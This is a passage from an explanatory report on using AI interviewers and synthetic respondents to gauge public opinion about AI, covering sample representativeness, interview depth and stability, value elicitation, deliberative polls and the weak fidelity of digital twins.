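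Weighting the answers to match the world's population would by itself reduce a typical round to the equivalent of about 350 people. The effective sample size falls further, to 189, because the calculation couldn't match some participants to any group in the population data.

The shortage of rural participants is a bigger problem. When Hadfield weighted by country and by urban or rural home, the effective sample size fell to about 96, because a few rural participants had to represent a very large number of people. A random sample of 96 has a margin of error of ten points. Even that is optimistic, since it assumes that villagers who belong to an online research panel think like their neighbours who don't. The participants also seem to use AI unusually often. The Index reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month. If that were true of adults worldwide, almost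 four billion people would be doing it, far more than the roughly 2.9 billion monthly users that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI together reported for all purposes. The 67% is probably much closer to the rate among people who take paid online studies than to the rate among all adults.

Global Dialogues represents members of an online panel who can take part in one of seven languages, with each part of the world represented roughly in proportion to its population. That group is much broader than the staff of an AI company but, as with Anthropic's interviews, the answers are better evidence of which concerns exist than of how many people share them.

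The number of participants is uncertain. The Index lists more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 gives over 10,000 in six rounds. The figures in Hadfield's paper add up to 7,522.

### Better translation and speech

AI has lowered the language barrier since Rappler had trouble with transcription. PRISM ran in English in late 2023, Global Dialogues used seven languages in 2025, and Anthropic interviewed people in 70 that December. The three projects had different aims, so the increase doesn't reflect technical progress alone, but few earlier studies could have afforded human interviewers in 70 languages.

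It is less clear how well these systems understand what people mean. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with local groups to test AI models on practical questions about civic life. Most of the models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied local context. An AI interviewer with the same weakness could speak fluent Sinhala and still fail to ask a needed follow-up question about a local official, so counting the languages a model can use isn't enough to detect the problem.

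Speech and translation would add little to the cost of each interview. Even if speech made the model ten times as expensive to run, a short interview would cost 73 cents, still well below a paid participant's fee. But having native speakers test the model in a language costs the same whether that language has one million speakers or a hundred million, so small languages will tend to get less testing. People without an internet connection would still be left out, even with better translation.

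### Phone calls and messages

Phone calls can reach some of the people who are offline. ITU reports that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with the 32% of the population who use the internet. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed people about AI between November 2024 and January 2025. According to UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology*, the polling agency GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mostly by telephone, with web surveys in Germany and the United States. That is about 70 times the average number of participants per country in a round of Global Dialogues. In some cases GeoPoll dialled random numbers and used quotas for age, gender and education.

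A human caller must be paid for unanswered calls as well as finished interviews. If a caller earns $6 an hour and completes two interviews an hour, each interview costs $3 in wages. An AI caller could save most of that money, provided it could understand the respondent's language over a poor line. People who can't read could also take part, and they wouldn't need a smartphone or a data plan.

Interviews by messaging app would be cheaper but would reach fewer people, because an app needs an internet connection and only 28% of Africans have mobile internet on their own device. The organiser could pay for the data, but it would be harder to supply phones or teach people to use them. Ordinary text messages work on simple phones, but participants have to be able to read and write.

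### Local partners and visits in person

Local organisations can find people who would ignore an unfamiliar company, and they know which questions make sense. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. For their project, Samiksha, Karya's workers wrote questions for AI systems and judged the answers. The project produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 evaluations, covering health, farming, education and law.

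Samiksha tested AI models rather than asking people what they value, but the same network could presumably do both. It offers good evidence that a partner can find large numbers of people who work in languages that global projects neglect. It is weaker evidence that a partner can reach people with no technology, since the workers do digital tasks. A partner also adds a large fixed cost. If hiring and training local staff cost $50,000, that would be $50 per participant for 1,000 people, but $5 for 10,000. The partner may also introduce bias through its choice of whom to approach.

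Interviewers have to visit people who don't have a phone. In its international surveys, Gallup telephones people in countries where more than about 80% of the population can be reached by phone, and interviews face to face elsewhere, in the local language. The average low-income country is well below that threshold. For face-to-face surveys, Gallup chooses small areas at random and then interviews people within them. This takes much less travel than visiting addresses scattered across a whole country, but neighbours often have similar views, so a researcher usually learns less from 1,000 interviews gathered this way than from 1,000 spread evenly.

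Surveys that send interviewers to people's homes can produce good samples even where few people are online. Afrobarometer, which does this across Africa, questioned 53,444 people in 39 countries in its ninth round. In Hadfield's analysis, its sample scored 0.53 for country, gender and age when measured against the populations of those countries, and had an effective sample size of 16,152.

### Where extra money does most good

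Oversampling means recruiting more people from a group than would otherwise take part, or more than its share of the population, so that there are enough to describe it well. Suppose 40% of a population is rural but only 10% of a sample of 1,000. To match the population, each rural answer needs a weight of 4 and each urban answer a weight of two-thirds, which reduces the effective sample size to 500. The organiser could restore the effective size to 1,000 by doubling the sample with the same mix of people, or by replacing 300 of the urban participants with rural ones. Replacing them would be cheaper if each new rural interview cost less than about 4.3 times as much as an ordinary one.

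Oversampling can also give small countries more of a voice. Hadfield proposes making each group's target proportional to the square root of its population. A country with 100 times as many people as its neighbour would then get ten times as many places, not 100 times. The total cost stays about the same if interviews cost the same everywhere. The worldwide average becomes somewhat less precise, though, because the organiser has to give each answer from a small country less weight when calculating it.

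Chatbot interviews work better when combined with visits to people who are offline. Imagine a country where a quarter of adults are offline, and opposition to some use of AI is 20 percentage points higher among them than among people online. A consultation that reaches only internet users will underestimate national opposition by five points, however many of them it interviews. At an illustrative $40 per visit, the organiser could interview a random sample of 1,000 offline people for $40,000. This would measure their views to within about three points, adding less than one point of uncertainty to the national result, though clustering the visits would make the estimate somewhat less precise. At 12 cents each, the same money would buy about 333,000 more interviews with chatbot users, but the five-point error would remain.

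## Whether short AI interviews produce considered answers

Even a perfect sample is of limited use if the people in it have never thought about the question. Critics often call short AI interviews shallow, a word that covers at least three complaints:

- The answers are *brief*. People write a line or two and give few reasons.
- The answers are *unstable*. People make something up on the spot and would say something different next week.
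- The answers are *untested*. People may hold a view firmly without ever having checked it against the facts or against someone who disagrees.

An interview can have one of these faults without the others. Someone can talk for an hour and contradict themselves the next day, while someone else may give a one-word refusal that they have held to through decades of argument. Advocates of deliberation want *considered judgements*, which are views people hold after hearing information, reasons and counterarguments, so longer answers alone would not satisfy them.

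The worry about unstable answers goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between surveys, and their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the older answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded that fewer than one in five had a real, stable opinion on the question and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

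Other researchers, notably Christopher Achen, blamed the questions for unstable answers. Someone with a steady opinion may choose "agree" one year and "not sure" the next because neither option fits well. If Achen was right, an AI interviewer should help, since people can explain what they mean. If Converse was right, follow-up questions could make the answers worse by pressing people to justify an opinion they don't have. Many would give one anyway. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", a law that didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion.

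### Longer answers and more reasons

Short answers are the problem AI interviewers handle best. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested a chatbot on 1,800 Americans for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupation. A third of the participants took an ordinary survey, and another third had a chatbot that could ask one follow-up question per answer, usually for more detail. The remaining third had a chatbot with a different job, described below. The experiment ran in July 2024 on a model descended from GPT-3, so current systems would probably do better.

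Human coders, who didn't know which version of the survey a person had taken, judged answers about national problems and the economy to be more specific and better explained when the chatbot had asked follow-up questions. They found no difference in the other qualities they rated. The follow-up questions slightly worsened respondents' experience, which the researchers measured by dropouts and ratings of the survey.

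A survey can also get longer answers without AI by asking "why?". Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AI interviews in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024 they asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. Some participants then had to explain their position in a text box. Others discussed it with an AI interviewer instructed to ask up to three follow-up questions.

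People who talked to the AI wrote over twice as much as people who got a text box, adding 70 words about immigration and 57 about tariffs. They also gave more reasons, by an average of 0.75 on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs. The typical survey took up to 14.5 minutes with an AI interview and under 7 minutes with no follow-up. Participants were about equally satisfied, even though the longer surveys paid the same $3.

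The extra reasons people give when asked for more may not be the ones that led them to their opinions. Someone who has just said that tariffs are bad can probably think of a third argument against tariffs, even if that argument never mattered to them.

### Ten minutes on migration

In a German study, *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 members of online panels to a short interview about migration with an AI, by voice, by typed chat, or by whichever of the two they preferred. The interviews took place in September and October 2025. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire containing all the migration questions from Germany's national election study.

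The researchers could analyse data from only 571 people, 55% of those they had assigned. They lost about a quarter of the original group because participants had to type an identification number into the interview window, and the number often didn't match the one in the questionnaire. Many others didn't finish the interview, especially if they had to use voice.

The matching problem is easy to fix, since software can pass the number along automatically. The problem probably had little to do with people's views on migration, although it may have removed some who were less comfortable with computers. The unfinished interviews are a more serious loss, because people who found it unpleasant or impossible to talk to a machine are missing from the results, including the ratings of how pleasant the interview was.

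Voice and chat interviews both lasted about ten minutes. Participants produced an average of 609 words by voice and 300 by chat, though a few very long chats raised that second average, and the median chat had 222 words. But typed answers used longer sentences and denser language, so the voice interviews didn't necessarily contain twice as much thought.

The interviews showed differences that did not appear in the questionnaire answers. Supporters of the centre-left SPD and the pro-business FDP were fairly close on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it, at 5.2 and 6.6. But in the interviews, 19% of passages from SPD supporters were about social cohesion, compared with 9% from FDP supporters, who tended to begin with the labour market. A policymaker who saw only the scale scores might expect the same policy to satisfy both groups.

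Participants as a whole talked more about government failure, social cohesion and border control than about threats to German culture, a subject researchers have studied heavily. Wuttke and colleagues present the party comparisons as illustrations, not estimates for all German voters. The interview always came before the questionnaire, so it may have influenced the answers on the scale.

The transcripts contained little evidence or explanation. The researchers used a language model to divide them into about 16,000 short passages and label each by type of argument, then checked its work. Plain assertions or value judgements made up 51% to 58% of the arguments from each party's supporters, personal anecdotes 9% to 11%, and statistics less than 2%. Explanations of cause and effect ranged from 12% among supporters of the anti-immigration AfD to 21% among supporters of the left-wing party Die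 Linke.

People often talk about politics this way, so the interviewer may not be at fault. It also had instructions to stay neutral and did not challenge anyone to back up a claim, which means that even 600 words can leave a view untested.

### When to stop

Typed answers in the German study began to get shorter after about ten turns, and they shortened much more than spoken ones. Participants found the interview more engaging than the questionnaire, and most said it captured their views much better. Yet many would choose the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed. Participants who chose voice over chat strongly preferred the interview, but most of those given the choice picked chat.

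Anthropic's interview with Claude users had about eight questions, so it would have ended before typical German participants tired. But some of the most useful answers may come later. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) had GPT-4 ask Americans who owned no shares why they didn't invest, in interviews that lasted 30 minutes on average. More than 95% of participants answered every question, although their pay didn't depend on it, and their answers didn't get shorter as the interview went on.

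In a later version of the paper, Chopra and Haaland compared people's first answers with what they said afterwards. People's underlying ideas of how investing works consistently emerged later in the interview. One such idea was that owning shares means actively choosing and trading them. A separate survey found that people who owned shares and people who didn't differed on this. An interviewer who stopped after the opening answers could have recorded a lack of money or knowledge and missed the belief that made both seem like obstacles.

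It is unclear why typing tired people in one study but not the other. The Americans were discussing their own finances, which may have held their attention better than national policy. The interviewers also ran on different models, and the choice of model can considerably change the length of an interview. Shortly before their fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, but GPT-5 asked too many follow-up questions and lost focus, so they kept GPT-4o. A company that upgrades its interviewer's model halfway through a consultation could therefore change the answers, even if the script stays the same.

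### Agreeing with the chatbot

An interviewer can try to prevent misunderstandings by summarising an answer and asking whether the summary is right. Barari and colleagues tested a simple version of this on the remaining third of their participants. The chatbot put each answer into a category, such as a type of national problem, and asked the person to confirm it.

Participants accepted the category the chatbot proposed 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Human coders, working from samples of 100 answers per question, agreed with 61% to 91% of its choices. The gap was especially wide when people explained why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, with participants accepting 96% of the categories and coders 67%. Fewer than 5% of participants said none of the categories fitted, while coders said so for 10% to 40% of answers.

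Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes. The coders may have been wrong in some cases, since participants know best what they meant. But a participant's approval is weak evidence that a summary is accurate. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude paraphrased most answers before moving on, and a participant who didn't object may have just wanted to get to the next question.

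### AI and human interviewers

*Can AI interview?* compared AI and human interviewers in an experiment with 41 university students. Twenty students typed to an AI and 21 to a person in the next room, about times when they had needed help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and the typical interview took just under half an hour. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own server. On the first day it repeated questions and once produced long passages of irrelevant text, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system.

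| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI collected 65% more text because it asked questions faster. The differences in specificity and length of each answer could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to establish that the AI and human interviewers were equally good. The results are consistent with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity.

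Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped questions, while none of the students who didn't talk to it did. The five may have found it easier to refuse a machine or grown tired of its follow-up questions.

The human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, and they interviewed by typing, without tone of voice or facial expression. Evidence comparing AI with expert interviewers is thinner. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) tested three chatbots on 399 people. Two of the chatbots were based on language models, and the third asked fixed questions. Wuttke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI interviewers collect less rich material than experts do.

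Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale* quotes a more favourable result from the developers of an AI interviewing platform. Sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics rated the platform's transcripts about as highly as the work of an average human expert under the same conditions. But according to *Can AI interview?*, the developers' study did not compare AI-led interviews with human-led ones, so the students were presumably judging the transcripts against what they imagined an expert would have done.

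Expert interviewers are hardly an option for a consultation with 80,000 people, so the realistic alternative to AI interviews is a questionnaire. An organiser could still afford to have experts interview a few dozen people beforehand, to find out which questions the AI should ask.

### Whether people stand by their answers

Austin and colleagues tested stability by asking their questions on immigration and tariffs again later in the same survey. Some people would change their answers anyway, so the useful comparison is with participants who had no follow-up discussion. People who discussed their answer with the AI were 13 percentage points more likely than that group to change it on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. Having to explain an answer in a text box also seemed to make people more likely to change it, by 6 points on immigration and 3 on tariffs.

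Participants who talked to the AI moved towards the ends of the seven-point scale by 0.06 points on immigration and 0.05 on tariffs, compared with the group that had no follow-up. These effects are tiny, partly because most people didn't change their answer. The order of the questions had a larger effect on immigration. People who talked to the AI before they first saw the scale were 0.35 points more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, but there was no such effect on tariffs.

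Austin and colleagues suggest that the interview may prompt a kind of deliberation within one person's head. If so, some participants discovered that their first answer didn't match what they really thought. They may also have talked themselves further into a position because nobody was arguing the other side, as the AI pushed back in at most about 5% of interviews. The experiment took place in a single session. Asking everyone again a month later would help separate these explanations, since people who had learned something should keep their new answer.

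An AI interview can alter the opinions it is meant to record. If the same closed question gets different results in an interview and in an ordinary survey, the difference may come from the interview itself rather than from who took part.

Chopra and Haaland found stronger evidence of stability in what people did. According to their trial registry entry, they returned in May 2024 to 266 of the people they had interviewed the previous summer. They measured, with money at stake, how much participants wanted insurance against investment losses, how much they would pay for an investment course, and what they believed about the performance of actively managed funds. The interviews predicted economic behaviour eight months later. This would be hard to explain if people had invented their reasons on the spot.

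However, everyone in that study had gone years without owning shares. Few people have comparable experience of deciding how a chatbot should behave. The result therefore supports using short interviews to learn about people's jobs, money and use of AI, where they have made real choices. It gives much weaker support for using such interviews to settle rules for AI systems.

### Asking which value is wiser

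One way around this problem is to ask about choices people have made in their own lives, then work out what those choices imply for an AI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call their version Moral Graph Elicitation. It works as follows:

1. The participant considers a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion and asks what to do.
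2. An AI interviewer asks what matters in responding to it. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer asks about meaningful choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to at the time.
3. The AI turns the answers into a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge whether one value is wiser than the other in that situation.
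5. Software combines their judgements into a *moral graph*, a network in which arrows lead from each value to the ones people considered wiser.

The cards leave out merely practical criteria. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place intimate enough for a real conversation reveals a value, but needing the restaurant to be open does not.

The method also distinguishes between values that share a name. One person may use "honesty" to mean admitting the limits of their evidence, and another may use it to mean saying what they feel even when it is hard. An AI that followed the first meaning would answer a medical question quite differently from one that followed the second.

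Each arrow in the graph records a situation and two values, A and B. B is wiser than A if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A in that situation, either because B clarifies what was important about A or because it balances A against something else. For example, "tell the truth when the other person can make use of it" might replace "always tell the truth" for someone comforting a grieving friend. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to voting or averaging, which they think would favour the most common values over better ones that only a few people have learned.

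A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people's values had ranked above their own. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose towards the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. Participants also said the process gave them a better idea of what was important to them.

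Asking people about a past choice and having them compare value cards goes further than an ordinary interview, because a past choice is harder to make up than an opinion and the cards expose people to values they may not have considered. But participants only read a short text about each value. They can't ask the person behind a card what happened when that person followed it, and nobody disputes their judgement that one card is wiser than another.

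The approval figures also call for some caution, because participants were approving cards that an AI had written. Barari and colleagues found that people were too ready to agree in this situation. Participants could also feel well represented by one card and still choose a different one a month later.

Asking people about their personal values can also miss disagreements about policy. Two people might both want to help a pregnant teenager find wise advice, yet support opposite abortion laws. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not well suited to conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They also left training a model on the graph to later work.

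### What discussion changes

Deliberative polls show how much opinions can change when people hear from one another. In this method, which James Fishkin developed, a random sample of the public first answers a questionnaire. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts with competing views before answering the questionnaire again.

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, while a comparison group stayed at home. Before the event, nearly 80% of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, about 40% did. The Democrats became less supportive of some ambitious spending proposals.

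Austin and colleagues' AI interviews covered much the same subject, but they changed opinions very little and, if anything, moved them away from the centre. The two studies asked different questions five years apart, and a weekend is far longer than an interview. Still, the contrast suggests that explaining your own view to a neutral listener is a poor substitute for hearing other people's views.

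Travel, hotels and trained moderators make such weekends expensive. Stanford University's online platform replaces the human moderator with software that manages a queue of speakers, limits how long each person talks and encourages quiet people to join in. In 2021, 962 Americans used it to discuss climate and energy policy, and their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The following year, Meta, the owner of Facebook, used it to consult more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. Support for giving the virtual reality platform's owners access to video from members-only spaces rose by roughly ten points.

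Discussion changes some opinions more than others. In 2002, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, on expanding the local airport and on sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half began with taxes, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussion from the effect of being invited and reading the briefing. Discussion had only a slight effect on views about the airport, a well-known local controversy. It had a much larger effect on views about sharing tax revenue, which few people had thought much about.

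Most adults have probably thought about whether they could lose their job to a machine, and a 15-minute interview may be enough to find out how they feel about it. Far fewer have considered when a chatbot should report a user to the police, so their first answer to that question is more likely to change.

The change in answers between a deliberative poll's questionnaires is good evidence that many first answers were provisional, but it doesn't prove that the final ones are better. The organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, and participants may drift towards whatever seems respectable in their group. People willing to give up a weekend are also unusual, even if the organisers chose them at random.

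In an hour-long discussion among ten people, each person gets about six minutes to speak, less than in a ten-minute interview with an AI, and spends the other 54 listening. An AI interviewer could replace some of what people hear from each other by supplying facts and counterarguments, but it would have to give up the neutrality that Austin and Wuttke both required of theirs.

It would be harder for an AI to replace the other people in a group discussion. Someone who wants chatbots to alert the authorities whenever a user mentions suicide might meet a person who once confided in a chatbot because it wouldn't tell anyone. They would have to explain to that person why the rule is still worth having, and either might change their mind. An AI can describe the objection or act it out, but it has nothing to lose if the participant ignores it.

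At the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends, paying someone for four hours of online discussion would cost $48, compared with $2 for a ten-minute interview. An organiser could combine the two by interviewing everyone and paying 500 randomly chosen people a total of $24,000 to answer the main interview questions, discuss them, and answer them again. The organiser could then rely most on the interviewees' answers to the questions on which the 500 barely changed their views.

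## Whether AI systems can stand in for people who do not take part

Interviews and weekend discussions both depend on people taking part. Billions of people are offline, and many others don't want to spend their time answering an AI company's questions. Some researchers and companies therefore want to use AI systems to supply the missing views.

Two kinds of AI system could stand in for people who do not take part. A *synthetic respondent* is a language model prompted to answer as a described person or group would, so the organiser doesn't have to talk to anyone who fits the description. An *agent representative* interviews a real person and then argues for that person in a discussion. That person can read what the agent wrote and object, but nobody can do this for a synthetic respondent because it doesn't speak for a particular real person.

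### How researchers build synthetic respondents

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a set of traits, such as age, sex, region, education and political party. They may draw these from population statistics or copy them from someone who took part in an earlier survey.
2. They turn the traits into a prompt. Some simply list them, while others write them up as an interview or have a language model invent a life story to go with them.
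3. They put a survey question to the model. They can have it write out an answer, or look at the probability it assigns to each option.
4. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions and add up the answers as if they came from a poll.

A description and a question might take 500 tokens and cost about a tenth of a cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. (Someone who secretly used a model this way to collect survey panel payments would be committing the fraud that Sean Westwood warned about.) When the description comes from detailed records of one real person, such as their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, researchers often call the result a *digital twin*.

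*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), by James Bisbee and colleagues, tested early synthetic respondents by giving ChatGPT the characteristics of real people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study and having it answer as each of them. The questions were "feeling thermometers", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards various groups. ChatGPT's average scores were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than real people's, and the relationships between people's traits and their answers were often wrong.

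Synthetic respondents vary less than real people partly because a model can give the most likely answer every time. If 60% of the people who fit a description would say yes to a question, a model used this way will produce a yes from 100% of the synthetic respondents with that description. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the model's probabilities instead of a single answer, but only if those probabilities match the real split.

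### Familiar questions and new ones

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still estimated public opinion poorly in a September 2026 test at Pew Research Center. The test, reported in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), compared the answers of digital twins with the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins' errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

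Smith (2026), in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. These faults can be hard to see in a national figure. For example, in a country split equally between Democrats and Republicans, where 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a rule for AI, national support is 57.5%. If the twins put support at 95% and 15%, their national estimate is 55%, only 2.5 points too low. But their estimates are 25 points too high for Democrats and 30 points too low for Republicans, so the gap between the parties appears to be 80 points instead of 25.

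The survey company Verasight tested a system called THESEUS in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, its error reached 12.8 points.

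Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly and publish the results online. A model can get that question right because it has learned from those polls, even if it can't predict what people think about anything else. A consultation about how chatbots should behave mostly needs answers to questions that nobody has polled.

Adding synthetic respondents barely reduces the error either. When Verasight increased their number from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. With random samples of real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the typical error by about two-thirds. An error of 6.7 points is roughly what a random sample of a few dozen people would give. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the results, and some of these changes made them worse.

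Verasight's errors ran in the opposite direction from Pew's. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans because it pulled every group towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. An organiser therefore can't apply a standard correction to synthetic answers, because the right correction depends on the system and probably on the question.

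Election results can test synthetic data without relying on another poll. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with averages of real polls in 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4, using a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, because a single extra miss of 20 points would produce the whole gap. But elections also favor simulation, since the candidates are well known and the news is full of polls.

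### Right averages, wrong groups

Anyone who wants to know who holds which view needs more than a correct total. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, score simulations on three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Accuracy* is how close the model comes to each group's real answers, on average.
- *Adaptability* is whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount. A model that doubles the real differences and one that halves them both score 0.5.
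- *Structure* is whether the groups that resemble each other in the simulation are the ones that resemble each other in the survey.

The overall score multiplies the three and takes the cube root, so a model that fails completely on one measure gets zero:

**score = ∛(accuracy × adaptability × structure)**

Suppose a rule has the support of 40% of rural people, 45% of suburban people and 65% of city dwellers, and the three groups are the same size. A model estimates 40%, 65% and 45% respectively. Its national total of 50% is correct. Its errors for the three groups are 0, 20 and 20 points, which gives an accuracy of 0.87. The groups differ by as much as they should, so adaptability is 1. But the model puts city opinion close to rural opinion, when suburban opinion is actually closer, so structure is 0 and the overall score is too. A politician who relied on this model to build support for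 the rule would try to win over city dwellers when suburban people support it less.

A model that gave every group 50% would have a higher accuracy, 0.90, even though it wouldn't distinguish between the groups. Reporting only this kind of accuracy can therefore be very misleading.

da Silva and colleagues tested seven recent models and an older one on World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the survey's respondents into as many as 687 groups, by country, age, education and other traits. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of extracting the answer, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164.

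Most of these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and only four of the combinations used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so the strongest current models may do better. But a structure score near zero means that the models' answers showed almost nothing about which groups were alike, and they would have to improve greatly to be useful for describing groups.

Further training on Mexican survey data moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, but their overall scores within Mexico fell slightly. A company could truthfully advertise such a model as better matched to Mexico even though it represented the differences between Mexicans less accurately.

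A related failure appears across questions. Williams and others, in 2026 work cited by da Silva and colleagues, warn that matching the share of people who hold each view can hide a failure to match which views go together. Suppose half of a population wants chatbots to keep every conversation private, and half wants them to alert the police when a user seems dangerous. These could be two separate camps that need a compromise, or mostly the same people, who haven't noticed a conflict in their own views and should be asked about it. An organiser can't tell which from the two percentages, even if both are correct. GPT-4o did reproduce many correlations in the 2025 study of associations among human attitudes, so the failure isn't inevitable, but an organiser would have to test for it each time.

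### Twins built from long interviews

The best case for simulation relies on better information about each person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each, the length of conversation Sam Altman imagined having with everyone on earth. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered other questions as that person. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), these simulations had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

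Researchers report relative accuracy because people don't always give the same answer twice. They ask each person the same questions on two occasions, then divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Another project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Its twins correctly predicted 72% of the answers that the researchers had held back, for a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

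A twin can score well on this measure without capturing what is distinctive about the person it models, because the most common answer is often right. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies and found that the correlation between their answers and those of the people they modelled averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) still reported that digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

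Twins of this kind also can't replace people who never take part, because building one requires a two-hour interview with the person it represents. They could make a consultation cheaper by answering later questions for people already interviewed. The weak correlations suggest that these answers would be least reliable for people with unusual views, as Ding and colleagues also found when predicting answers from small samples.

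In 2025, Jacy Reese Anthis (who later led the Google DeepMind study of agent representatives) and others argued that simulations were a promising research method and already good enough for pilot studies. Piloting a survey is much easier than replacing one. A simulation can reveal that a question is confusing or always produces the same answer before the organiser spends money on participants. If the simulation is wrong, the real participants will expose the mistake.

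### Groups that surveys miss

Organisers have the strongest reason to simulate people they can't reach, such as villagers without an internet connection, but simulation is also least trustworthy for these people. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the company's first test, synthetic samples came within four points of national figures on common political questions. The error averaged 10 points for subgroups and could reach 30 for the smallest.

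A language model learns about a group from text, but people who are offline write very little of that text, and outsiders write much of the rest. Developers can correct a model with survey data, but only for groups that surveys have covered. Da Silva and colleagues tried a method whose original training data combined Mexicans and Argentines in a single Spanish-language set, so they had to rebuild the set from Mexican answers alone. Modeling a minority within Mexico would require even more specific data, which may not exist.

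People who refuse surveys present a different difficulty. However detailed the prompt, a simulation trained on survey answers inherits the survey's self-selection.

Checking the simulation is just as hard. Suppose a national survey includes 20 people from a small minority. Their results would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so a researcher couldn't tell an excellent simulation from one that was 15 points out. A simulation can also look accurate because it matches a survey that is itself wrong. Pew Research Center notes that opt-in polls have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare views and behaviours, including support for political violence.

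An organiser could check a simulation by sending interviewers to 1,000 offline people and comparing their answers with the simulated ones. The organiser would then have a real sample's answers to those questions, so the simulation could save money only on later ones. Passing one test is weak evidence that a simulation will pass the next, since THESEUS was about two points out on one subject and nearly 13 on another.

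### How agents gain influence

An agent representative starts with its owner's own words, so it doesn't have to guess everything from a description, but it still has to infer what the owner would say about points the interview didn't cover. There is some evidence that it can. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo in which language models predicted people's individual policy choices better than their political orientation did. However, digital twins have had weak results on much the same task, even with more information, which is a reason for caution.

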